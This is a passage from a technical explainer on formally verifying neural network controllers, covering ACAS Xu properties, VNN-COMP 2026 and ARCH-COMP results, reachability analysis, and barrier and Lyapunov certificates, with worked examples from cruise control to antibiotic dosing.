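equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is true, and 0 when none is. Adding up the outputs for all the clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses, so asking whether the network can reach the maximum is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Whether any such algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

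Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. It implied that the worst cases of network verification do too. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Exponential time is therefore not known to be necessary for verification, but the refutation doesn't make verification easy. A verifier would have to translate the network into a 3-SAT formula to benefit from a faster 3-SAT algorithm, and the formula can have far more variables than the network has ReLUs, which may cancel the gain. None of the verifiers described here uses the result, because they all predate it.

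The worst case is a poor predictor of how much work verification typically takes. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of ReLU states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but Reluplex settled one property for 41 networks of that size with about 1.5 million splits in total.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

Those networks belong to ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance prototype that Bak and Tran later showed could steer an aircraft into a collision. Its developers trained 45 networks, which take up less than 3 MB, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB that had raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five options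 ("clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks they thought it should apply to, for a total of 171 queries. Reluplex settled 166 in about ten days of computing and timed out on the other five. Most of the properties held. Property 2, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Property 8 limited which advice may follow a "weak left" turn when vertical separation is large. Its counterexample was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

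The same networks and properties are now a routine test in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 queries, because the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools settled every query within the 116-second limit, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

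Property 1 best shows how much faster verification has become. It caps the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. In 2017 Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours on average for each network it settled, and it timed out on four others. In 2026 PyRAT took between one and three seconds for each of the 45 networks. Reluplex also timed out on property 7, which requires that one network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. GPUs explain only part of the progress, since the tool nnenum settled 183 queries correctly without one.

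Even with every query settled, most of the networks' behavior remains unchecked. Properties 1 and 2 apply only when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (more than ten miles), the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or slower. Properties 3 and 4 apply only when the intruder is almost directly ahead at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Together these four properties cover about 0.02% of the input range by volume, and 40 of the 45 networks have no other property. For those 40, no property constrains the advice when an intruder is closer than 1,500 feet or between 1,800 feet and ten miles away, such as an aircraft crossing from the side at two miles.

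The remaining six properties apply to one network each. Four of them concern only aircraft whose headings are within about half a degree of opposite. Property 7 is the only one that covers a network's full input range, and the network violates it. The volume of input space covered is a crude measure of safety, because much of the range is harmless, but the uncovered part includes many close encounters in which a wrong turn could be fatal.

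### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points, whether it was a proof or a counterexample, and a wrong one cost 150. Timeouts and "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then scaled the results so that each of the 24 groups of queries counted equally. Thirteen tools took part, including these six:

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Counted as wrong |
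|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation, with no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some of the difference comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but the results suggest that attacks find most counterexamples with little computation and that the extra computation of branch and bound is worthwhile mainly for proofs.

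Vibecheck, in second place, comes from Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code to their instructions. This took two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines known methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It came within 3% of a verifier built on years of research, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

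That clean record is encouraging but does not establish that Vibecheck is sound. The "wrong" column also includes missing or invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate received 955 such penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. More importantly, the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and declares a property proved if the extremes it finds are acceptable. Its developer says this method is unsound, yet SobolBox got credit for 115 ACAS Xu proofs and lost no points there. In a group of 200 queries about image transformers, the tool ACT declared every property proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks without confirmation that all its answers were right.

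The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Group of queries | Parameters per network | Input region | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | Random rings in the state space | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | Whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Boxes in five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each pixel value ±1/255 | 123 of 200 |
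| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to a photograph | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |

If the input region is small enough, most ReLUs never change state, and the verifier has to consider only the few that do. This lets it handle a network with 138 million parameters, but the result covers only that small region. The controllers in the first two rows are small enough for current tools to cover large regions of their state space. On the 80 drone queries, however, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck did well, and no other tool solved more than nine.

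### Robustness around one image

Many published results on large networks concern robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels of one image do not change its classification. Such a result does not cover a camera's full operating envelope, which includes every scene the camera may face, at every distance and in every light.

The margin varies even between inputs of the same network. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network. For three of them, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advice, but for the other two, a change of 0.05 did. A proof at one input therefore gives no assurance about other inputs. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network side by side, but succeeded only on small networks.

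MetaRoom, another group of queries in the 2026 competition, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are only on the order of 0.01 millimetres, or 0.00025 degrees for rotations. Covering one metre of straight-line travel would take about 50,000 such proofs, for one object in one room under fixed lighting.

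Many images have no proof of robustness, even for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classifies 84% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for only 66%. A network of the same design for changes of 8/255 classifies 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. These percentages describe the test images, so using them to predict performance on new images is a statistical claim, not a proof.

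This problem mostly does not arise for controllers that receive a few physical measurements instead of an image, because a verifier can divide their whole input range into boxes and check each one. The competition's twelve control queries use this approach for systems with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all twelve. Those queries combine the controller with a model of the plant, so they cover more than the network by itself.

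## Proving that the controlled system stays safe for a fixed time

Proving a temporal requirement takes a model of the plant as well as the network. For a fixed period, the usual method is reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the closed loop can reach in that period from the given starting states. If the set contains no unsafe states, the requirement holds for all of those starting states.

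### The calculation, step by step

Most digital controllers read their sensors at regular intervals and hold each command constant until the next reading. A reachability tool works through the same intervals:

1. Enclose all the starting states in one set.
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue for any state in the set, using bound propagation or a similar method.
3. Push the set through the plant equations for one control period, allowing every command within the bounds. This gives a set for the end of the period and a "tube" that covers all the moments in between.
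4. Check whether the tube overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Take the end set as the new starting set, and repeat until the time is up.

Each computed set contains every state the system can reach, but may also contain states it can't. If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the system is proven safe, but an overlap may consist only of states the system can't reach. To prove that the system violates the requirement, a tool must find an actual run that breaks it. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs first. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with rigorous error bounds, because ordinary simulations contain small numerical errors.

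### Why the error grows, and what splitting costs

Suppose the state is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, the controller issues $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The true state halves at every step. A tool that stores only ranges records that $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that $u$ depends on $x$. It therefore computes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the early methods that joined a network verifier to a separate plant tool often had large errors of this general sort.

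Better set shapes keep track of the dependence. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, the columns of a matrix $G$:

$$\{\,c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1\,\}.$$

In the example, $x = \beta$ and $u = -0.5\beta$, so the next state is exactly $0.5\beta$. Zonotopes also rotate without error, unlike boxes. An upright box must be $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as a square to contain it after a 45-degree turn, and the computed box grows by this factor at every turn. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times too wide.

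A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomial approximates the state as a function of the starting state and time, and the interval contains the approximation error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains how a tool finds a valid interval. The tool starts with a candidate interval, substitutes the polynomial and the candidate into the plant equations, and checks whether the resulting error fits inside the candidate. If the error doesn't fit, the tool tries a wider interval.

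Neither zonotopes nor low-order polynomials remove the error entirely, because the network and the nonlinear plant both bend the set into forms that these shapes can't match exactly. Each step therefore makes the computed set slightly too large. The network's bounds are looser over this larger set, so the error compounds in the next step.

Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces counters this, as it does for a network by itself. Shen and Chou cut a set into eight pieces, which reduced the computed volume from 92 to 28 and raised the running time on a graphics processor from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gain is smaller on some larger systems. For a robot arm with ten joints, 512 pieces narrowed the computed range of the hand's horizontal position only from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampled runs covered a range of 0.48. Halving the range of every state variable once gives 16 pieces for four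 variables and 4,096 for twelve.

### Cruise control, worked through

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark of the ARCH-COMP competition, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the acceleration of a car that follows another on a straight road. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. It issues a command every 0.1 seconds. At time zero the lead car receives a command to slow down at 2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap in metres must satisfy

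$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}},$$

where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the following car's speed in metres per second.

The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The starting gap is therefore at least 79 m, while the minimum gap required by the rule is at most 52.3 m at the start. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the requirement, taking from 0.12 seconds (immrax) to 3.2 seconds (CORA).

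A car that ignored the lead car and held 30.2 m/s would also pass this check. In 5 seconds the lead car covers about 139 m and the following car 151 m, which shrinks a 79 m gap to about 67 m. The following car would not break the rule until roughly 6.6 seconds. The proof therefore shows that the network follows the rule for the first 5 seconds, but not that it brakes when it has to.

The starting set also covers only a tiny part of the conditions found in real driving. If each car's speed can be anything from 0 to 40 m/s, the benchmark covers 1/40,000 of the possible pairs of speeds. Neither car is accelerating at the start, the lead car brakes much more gently than in an emergency stop, and no other car cuts in. Covering motorway driving would require a great many such proofs, with longer horizons and harder braking.

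### Where simulation looks safe and the proof fails

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The set of solved cases hardly changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. No benchmark controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The collision avoidance networks have nine outputs, one score for each possible advisory, and no other controller has more than six. Verifiers that examine a network by itself can handle far larger networks.

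The limits are clearest in three of the benchmarks. The quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within 5 seconds and stay in that range. The cart-pole must balance its pole, and the docking spacecraft must stay within its speed limit for 40 seconds.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s, in 1,024 pieces | Proved only for starting ranges 1% as wide |
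| Cart-pole | Proved in 227 s, only for starting ranges 40% as wide | No proof | No proof |
| Docking | No proof | No proof | Proved only for velocity ranges half as wide |

JuliaReach's developers say that simulations indicate the quadrotor and spacecraft controllers are correct, but their tool is not precise enough to prove it. Six of the quadrotor's starting quantities vary, so narrowing each range to 1% of its width leaves a trillionth of the original volume of starting states. CORA's result for the full range shows that the controller was correct and JuliaReach's bounds were too loose.

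The smaller docking range removes the difficult cases, in which the spacecraft starts just below the speed limit. With the velocities halved, the fastest starting speed is 0.198 m/s, about half the limit at the nearest corner. The proof covers spacecraft that start slowly, which were the least likely to break the limit.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failures to the curved speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grew extremely large over the 40 steps while its simulated runs stayed well behaved. For the cart-pole, they suggest that the difficulty comes from frequent control steps. If the controller updates every 0.02 seconds, as its stated delay suggests, 10 seconds takes 500 steps, ten times as many as the quadrotor needs, and each step adds to the overestimate of the reachable states.

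A small change to the model can also reverse the result. For a single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a controller whose commands stay constant between readings brings the angle into its target range within half a second and keeps it there for another half second. immrax can't represent such commands, so it analysed a controller that updates continuously and correctly found a run that reaches the range too late.

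### Collision avoidance: what was proved and what was refuted

VerticalCAS is related to the ACAS Xu system but advises pilots to climb or descend instead of turn. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 units. Once a second, the system picks the advisory that scores best given the altitude difference, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

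In the benchmark, the aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it, 25 seconds before the two lose horizontal separation. They must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps, however the pilot carries out the advice. For most advisories, the rules let the pilot choose among a few accelerations. The CORA and CROWN-Reach analyses simplified this by having the pilot always choose the middle one in one set of cases and the one that brings the aircraft closer together in the other. The two tools gave the same results on all eight cases, and JuliaReach, which was run only with the middle choice, matched them on its four.

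| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Least helpful acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |

The refutations also disprove the full requirement, because each uses a response that the rules permit. The proofs are less conclusive. A pilot who varies the response from second to second could reach states that neither strategy covers. The least helpful choice now may also not be the least helpful over ten seconds, because it may trigger a stronger advisory. So even the 19.5 ft/s case is not fully proved.

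No advisory could have met the requirement in the two fastest descents, so the networks did not cause those violations. The strongest upward acceleration in the rules is a third of $g$, or 10.7 ft/s². An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 ft/s and immediately pulls up that hard is still only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds. These violations are also not near-collisions, because the aircraft are at least 15 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. They result from a badly chosen starting set and requirement. The outcome at 22.5 ft/s, however, does depend on what the system advises and how the pilot responds.

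### Training a controller to be easy to verify

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In the competition's navigation task, a robot must avoid a square obstacle for 6 seconds and finish in a goal region. One controller came from standard reinforcement learning and the other from training that rewards robustness. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the standard controller safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the robust one safe. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could not verify the standard controller but verified the robust one in under 8 seconds.

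Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this training works. Standard training passes one state at a time through the network. Theirs surrounds each state with a small box of radius $\varepsilon$, which represents sensor error, and pushes the whole box through the network as a zonotope. The result is a set of possible commands with centre $c$ and width $d_i$ in its $i$-th component. In the simpler of their two versions, training adjusts the weights to increase

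$$Q(s, c) - \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_i \ln d_i,$$

where $Q(s,c)$ is the predicted long-term score for issuing command $c$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network towards giving similar commands for similar states, and this is what keeps the sets small during reachability analysis.

With this method, Wendl and colleagues could verify controllers for perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard training. They also tested controllers trained against simulated attacks, a common way to improve robustness. These withstood the attacks used in training, but their provable worst-case performance was no better than that of standard controllers. The benefit of the method extends beyond CORA, since four different tools could verify the set-trained navigation controller and only two could verify the standard one.

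The drawbacks are moderate. For the navigation task, the simpler version took about 1.9 times as long to train as the standard method. It also produces more cautious controllers, and one controlling a drone's vertical flight reached its goal more slowly. A proof is still needed after this kind of training, because the penalty makes small sets likely but doesn't guarantee that they avoid the obstacle. Shen and Chou apply a similar penalty to the whole reachable tube over several steps, and report much tighter sets with only a slight loss in tracking accuracy.

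Calling a controller "robust" doesn't guarantee that it meets its requirement either. The competition includes two controllers for a double pendulum, "less robust" and "more robust". CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust one meets its requirement, which is to keep every angle and angular velocity between −1.7 and 2 for one second. The more robust one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and it fails when all four state variables start at 1.3, the top of their range. Nobody reports testing both controllers against the same requirement, so the results don't show which is better.

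### New methods and the size limit

The tools above mostly work forwards, one control step at a time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead joins copies of the network and the plant equations for every step into one long calculation. Its tool, CLIPPER, bounds the plant's nonlinear terms with flat surfaces, much as a verifier bounds a ReLU with straight lines, and passes the bounds back from the last step to the first. This preserves the links between steps. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER divides the problem into pieces by splitting either a neuron or the range of a state variable at any step. For the same number of pieces, allowing splits at intermediate steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

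On discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 cases and CORA solved eight. On cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60. Only six of CLIPPER's ten results prove that the system stays safe or reaches a goal. In the other four cases the requirement is false, and "solved" means that the tool computed a reachable set. The discrete-time models also leave out what happens between steps. CLIPPER and all the other tools compared failed on the quadrotor and docking cases. CORA was faster on the navigation tasks, probably because CLIPPER stores its results as boxes and the reachable set rotates as the robot turns.

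Another approach works from both ends. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute forwards from the starting states for most of the period, and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the two sets don't meet, and the forward sets have stayed clear of the unsafe states until then, the system is safe. They also doubled the number of neurons in the benchmark controllers, which gave the controller for a simple car model 1,000 neurons. For that model, the forward method alone took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 409 seconds to show that the car avoids the unsafe states and another 385 to show that it reaches its goal. FABRIC was slower than the forward method on an easier benchmark, and took about twice as long overall for a rotating body with six state variables.

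When a proof fails, ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, starts from the step where the reachable set touches an unsafe state and searches for other commands that would keep the plant safe. If none exists, it goes back one step and searches again, since changing only the last command before the violation may be too late. A solver then chooses a single set of changes that satisfies all the repairs together, and ReachECO repeats the proof. Retraining the network instead may introduce new faults elsewhere.

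Kresse and colleagues make this practical with an unusual type of controller, which divides the state space into a finite number of cells and issues one fixed command in each. A repair can therefore change a few cells and leave the others as they were. The controller also removes the error from bounding the network, since the command in each cell is known exactly.

They repaired five cruise controllers for a simpler model with two state variables and a lead car at constant speed. The proofs cover about 96% of the states in which the gap is under 100 m and the car is closing in but can still avoid a collision, a far larger share than in the competition's benchmark. For docking, they proved three controllers safe when starting from a larger region than the competition's, following the spacecraft for more than 850 steps until it docked. One controller needed no change, and the longest case took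 1.09 hours and changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In a third example, a controller for a car with two obstacles had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. The changes may have removed rare but real faults, or they may only have compensated for loose bounds from over-approximation, and the method doesn't distinguish between these cases. A small unnecessary change is usually acceptable to someone who needs a proof.

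These methods speed up proofs and extend them to larger starting sets and longer periods, but they do little to raise the limit on network size. CLIPPER used the competition's own small networks, and FABRIC used networks twice as large, which still had only about a thousand neurons. ReachECO covers much more of the state space, but only for its special type of controller and for systems with up to four state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

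Shen and Chou have gone furthest in that direction. They computed reachable sets for six linked drones with 72 state variables in 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average only 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. The calculation covered 2 seconds of flight with small starting errors, and they did not test a safety requirement. On longer flights of a single drone under a learned controller, the computed sets grew much looser, and some became infinitely large.

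## Proving safety with no time limit

A reachability calculation follows the plant forwards step by step, and its errors build up along the way, so its guarantees cover only a limited time. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, puts the practical limit at seconds, which is too short to establish the safety of a flight lasting several hours. To remove the time limit, engineers instead look for an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

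### One step that covers all time

The argument needs three facts: every starting state is in the set, no unsafe state is in it, and any control step that begins in the set stays in it. The plant is therefore safe for the first step and still in the set afterwards, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. Engineers need to analyse only one step, so errors do not accumulate.

The hard part is choosing the set. Suppose a car is closing in on another that drives at constant speed. The gap is $d$, the closing speed is $v$, and the car can brake at $B = 5$ m/s². The obvious choice is the set of states with $d > 0$, but it isn't invariant. A car 1 m behind the other and closing at 10 m/s is still in that set, and it is about to crash. Stopping the approach takes a distance of $v^2/(2B)$, so a better set is

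$$d > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

At 10 m/s this requires a gap of more than 10 m. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts in the set stays in it. A useful controller brakes only when it has to, and the proof must show that it always brakes early enough to keep the car in the set.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually describe an invariant set with a function of the state. A barrier function $h$ is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. With $g$ again standing for one step of the closed loop, the conditions are

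$$h(x) \ge 0 \text{ at every start}, \qquad h(x) < 0 \text{ at every unsafe state}, \qquad h(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(g(x)) \ge 0.$$

For the car, $h = d - v^2/(2B)$ works, minus a small margin so that the cars never touch. If the plant evolves continuously, the tutorial by Li and colleagues replaces the last condition with $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ wherever $h \ge 0$, for some $\alpha > 0$. The function can still fall, but the maximum rate shrinks to zero as $h$ does, so $h$ never becomes negative. The same inequality can also be used to correct a controller's commands during operation.

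A barrier function proves that the plant avoids bad states but not that it gets anywhere. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves stability, meaning that the plant settles at a target state $x^*$. It works like height in a bowl:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

In the earlier example, where the state halves at every step, $V = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the state converges from every starting point. In general, the condition holds only near the target. The states with $V(x) < \rho$, for a suitable $\rho$, then form an invariant set. This set is a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the plant returns to the target. If the certified set contains no unsafe states, the Lyapunov function also proves safety.

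The certified set must be large enough to contain the effect of disturbances. If they can raise $V$ by up to $\nu$ per step, the plant is guaranteed to stay inside only when $\rho \ge \nu/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.05$, the set has to extend to $V = 0.5$. A run of large disturbances could carry the plant out of a smaller set.

Network verifiers check properties over boxes, but the set where $V(x) < \rho$ usually has a curved edge. Requiring $V$ to decrease throughout a surrounding box is too strict and often fails even when $V$ is a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to show that, for every $x$ in the box, either $V(x) \ge \rho$, so the state is outside the set and doesn't matter, or $V$ decreases as required and the next state is still in the box.

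### Searching for a certificate

No general method finds a Lyapunov function for every nonlinear plant, as *Hyperlyve* (2026) notes, so researchers often train a neural network to be one. Usually, a program trains this network, and often the controller with it, to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. It then searches for states where a condition fails, adds them to the training data, and retrains, repeating this until the search finds no more. A sound verifier then checks the whole region, because satisfying the conditions at every sampled state doesn't guarantee that they hold at the states in between.

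Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, measured how much each part of the training contributes. The counterexample loop alone never produced a certificate for a cart-pole, because without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them. They therefore added an earlier stage, which samples states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. With only this first stage, every sampled run of the cart-pole returned to its target, but no certificate passed verification until the counterexample loop was added, after which all of them passed.

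Other methods include the verifier in training. Bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so a program can adjust the weights to improve the proven bound directly. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this made the result five times faster to verify than the counterexample loop did. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by training on zonotopes instead of points. Once the training error reaches zero, the barrier function is valid by construction.

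A plant may still be safe when the search for a certificate fails. Consider a plant with two state variables that moves from $(x, y)$ to $(2y,\ 0.1x)$. It is stable, because every two steps multiply both variables by 0.2. But $V = x^2 + y^2$ fails as a certificate. The point $(0, 1)$ is a counterexample, because the plant moves from there to $(2, 0)$ and $V$ rises from 1 to 4. The function $V = x^2 + 10y^2$ works, because it falls by at least 60% at every step.

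Every safe discrete-time system has a barrier function, because one can set $h$ to 1 on every reachable state and to −1 everywhere else. But writing that function down requires knowing which states are reachable. A practical search covers only functions that a particular network can represent, and it can fail because training gets stuck, the verifier's bounds are too loose or time runs out. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, proved that a certificate of their special type exists for every safe system of the kind they study, but their algorithm can still return "FAIL".

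### Proving a rule and checking the network against it

For some plants, people worked out what counts as safe behaviour long before anyone trained a network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse that knowledge in a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state without choosing among them. For the car, a simplified envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other acceleration $a$ for the next $T$ seconds only if the car could still stop in time afterwards:

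$$\frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B} \;<\; d - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2.$$

With a new decision every 0.1 seconds and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to about 4.7 m/s² when the gap is 12 m, but must brake when the gap is 11 m.

The first half of the method proves that every controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix decisions with differential equations, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It also yields an invariant set. The second half checks that the network's command obeys the envelope in every state of this set. This is a static requirement on the network alone, so checking it doesn't involve the plant's equations. If both halves succeed, the safety guarantee applies to the network with no time limit.

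These rules contain squares and products joined by many "and"s and "or"s, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed layout. Mosaic, the second part of Teuber and colleagues' work, lets these verifiers handle such rules. It encloses each curve between straight pieces and divides the inputs into regions so that the verifier never examines the same region twice. For collision avoidance, a simple rewriting of the rules could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

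The straight pieces can create false alarms. Around any counterexample, a ReLU network behaves as a single linear formula, so Mosaic can compute the whole region where that formula applies. An exact solver then checks whether the region contains a real violation of the original rule. This makes the method complete as well as sound and lets Mosaic list every region where a network breaks the rule.

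### Vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied this to larger networks that do the same job as VerticalCAS, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. They took the envelope from earlier work on the same family of systems. The networks are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The analysis covered every encounter in which the intruder flies level at a relative height of up to 8,000 feet, the system's own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 100 feet per second, and the two aircraft are 6 to 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

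| Previous advice | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
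| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot is already following advice to climb when the network switches to advising a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The invariant set excludes encounters that no advice could make safe, so this near collision was avoidable. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the networks than the refutations in the competition's benchmark, where no safe advice existed for the fastest descents. The counts don't measure the danger, because the regions differ in size and breaking a rule doesn't always lead to a collision.

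The two "safe" results don't cover moments when the network's output is "clear of conflict". A partial search also found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder wasn't flying level.

When the proof fails, a complete list of bad regions is still useful. Mitsch suggests using the list to retrain the network or to decide where a monitor should override the network. In another of Teuber and colleagues' examples, a network steering an airship through wind performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because it couldn't cope with certain unlikely gusts. They say a shortage of controllers that are actually safe with no time limit is now holding the method back.

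### Antibiotic dosing, worked through

The local rule can sometimes be a single line. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, and too much of it damages the kidneys. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, proved that a network choosing the doses never pushes the concentration in the blood above a ceiling, however long the treatment lasts. In their model, a dose $D$ contributes this concentration after $t$ hours:

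$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right).$$

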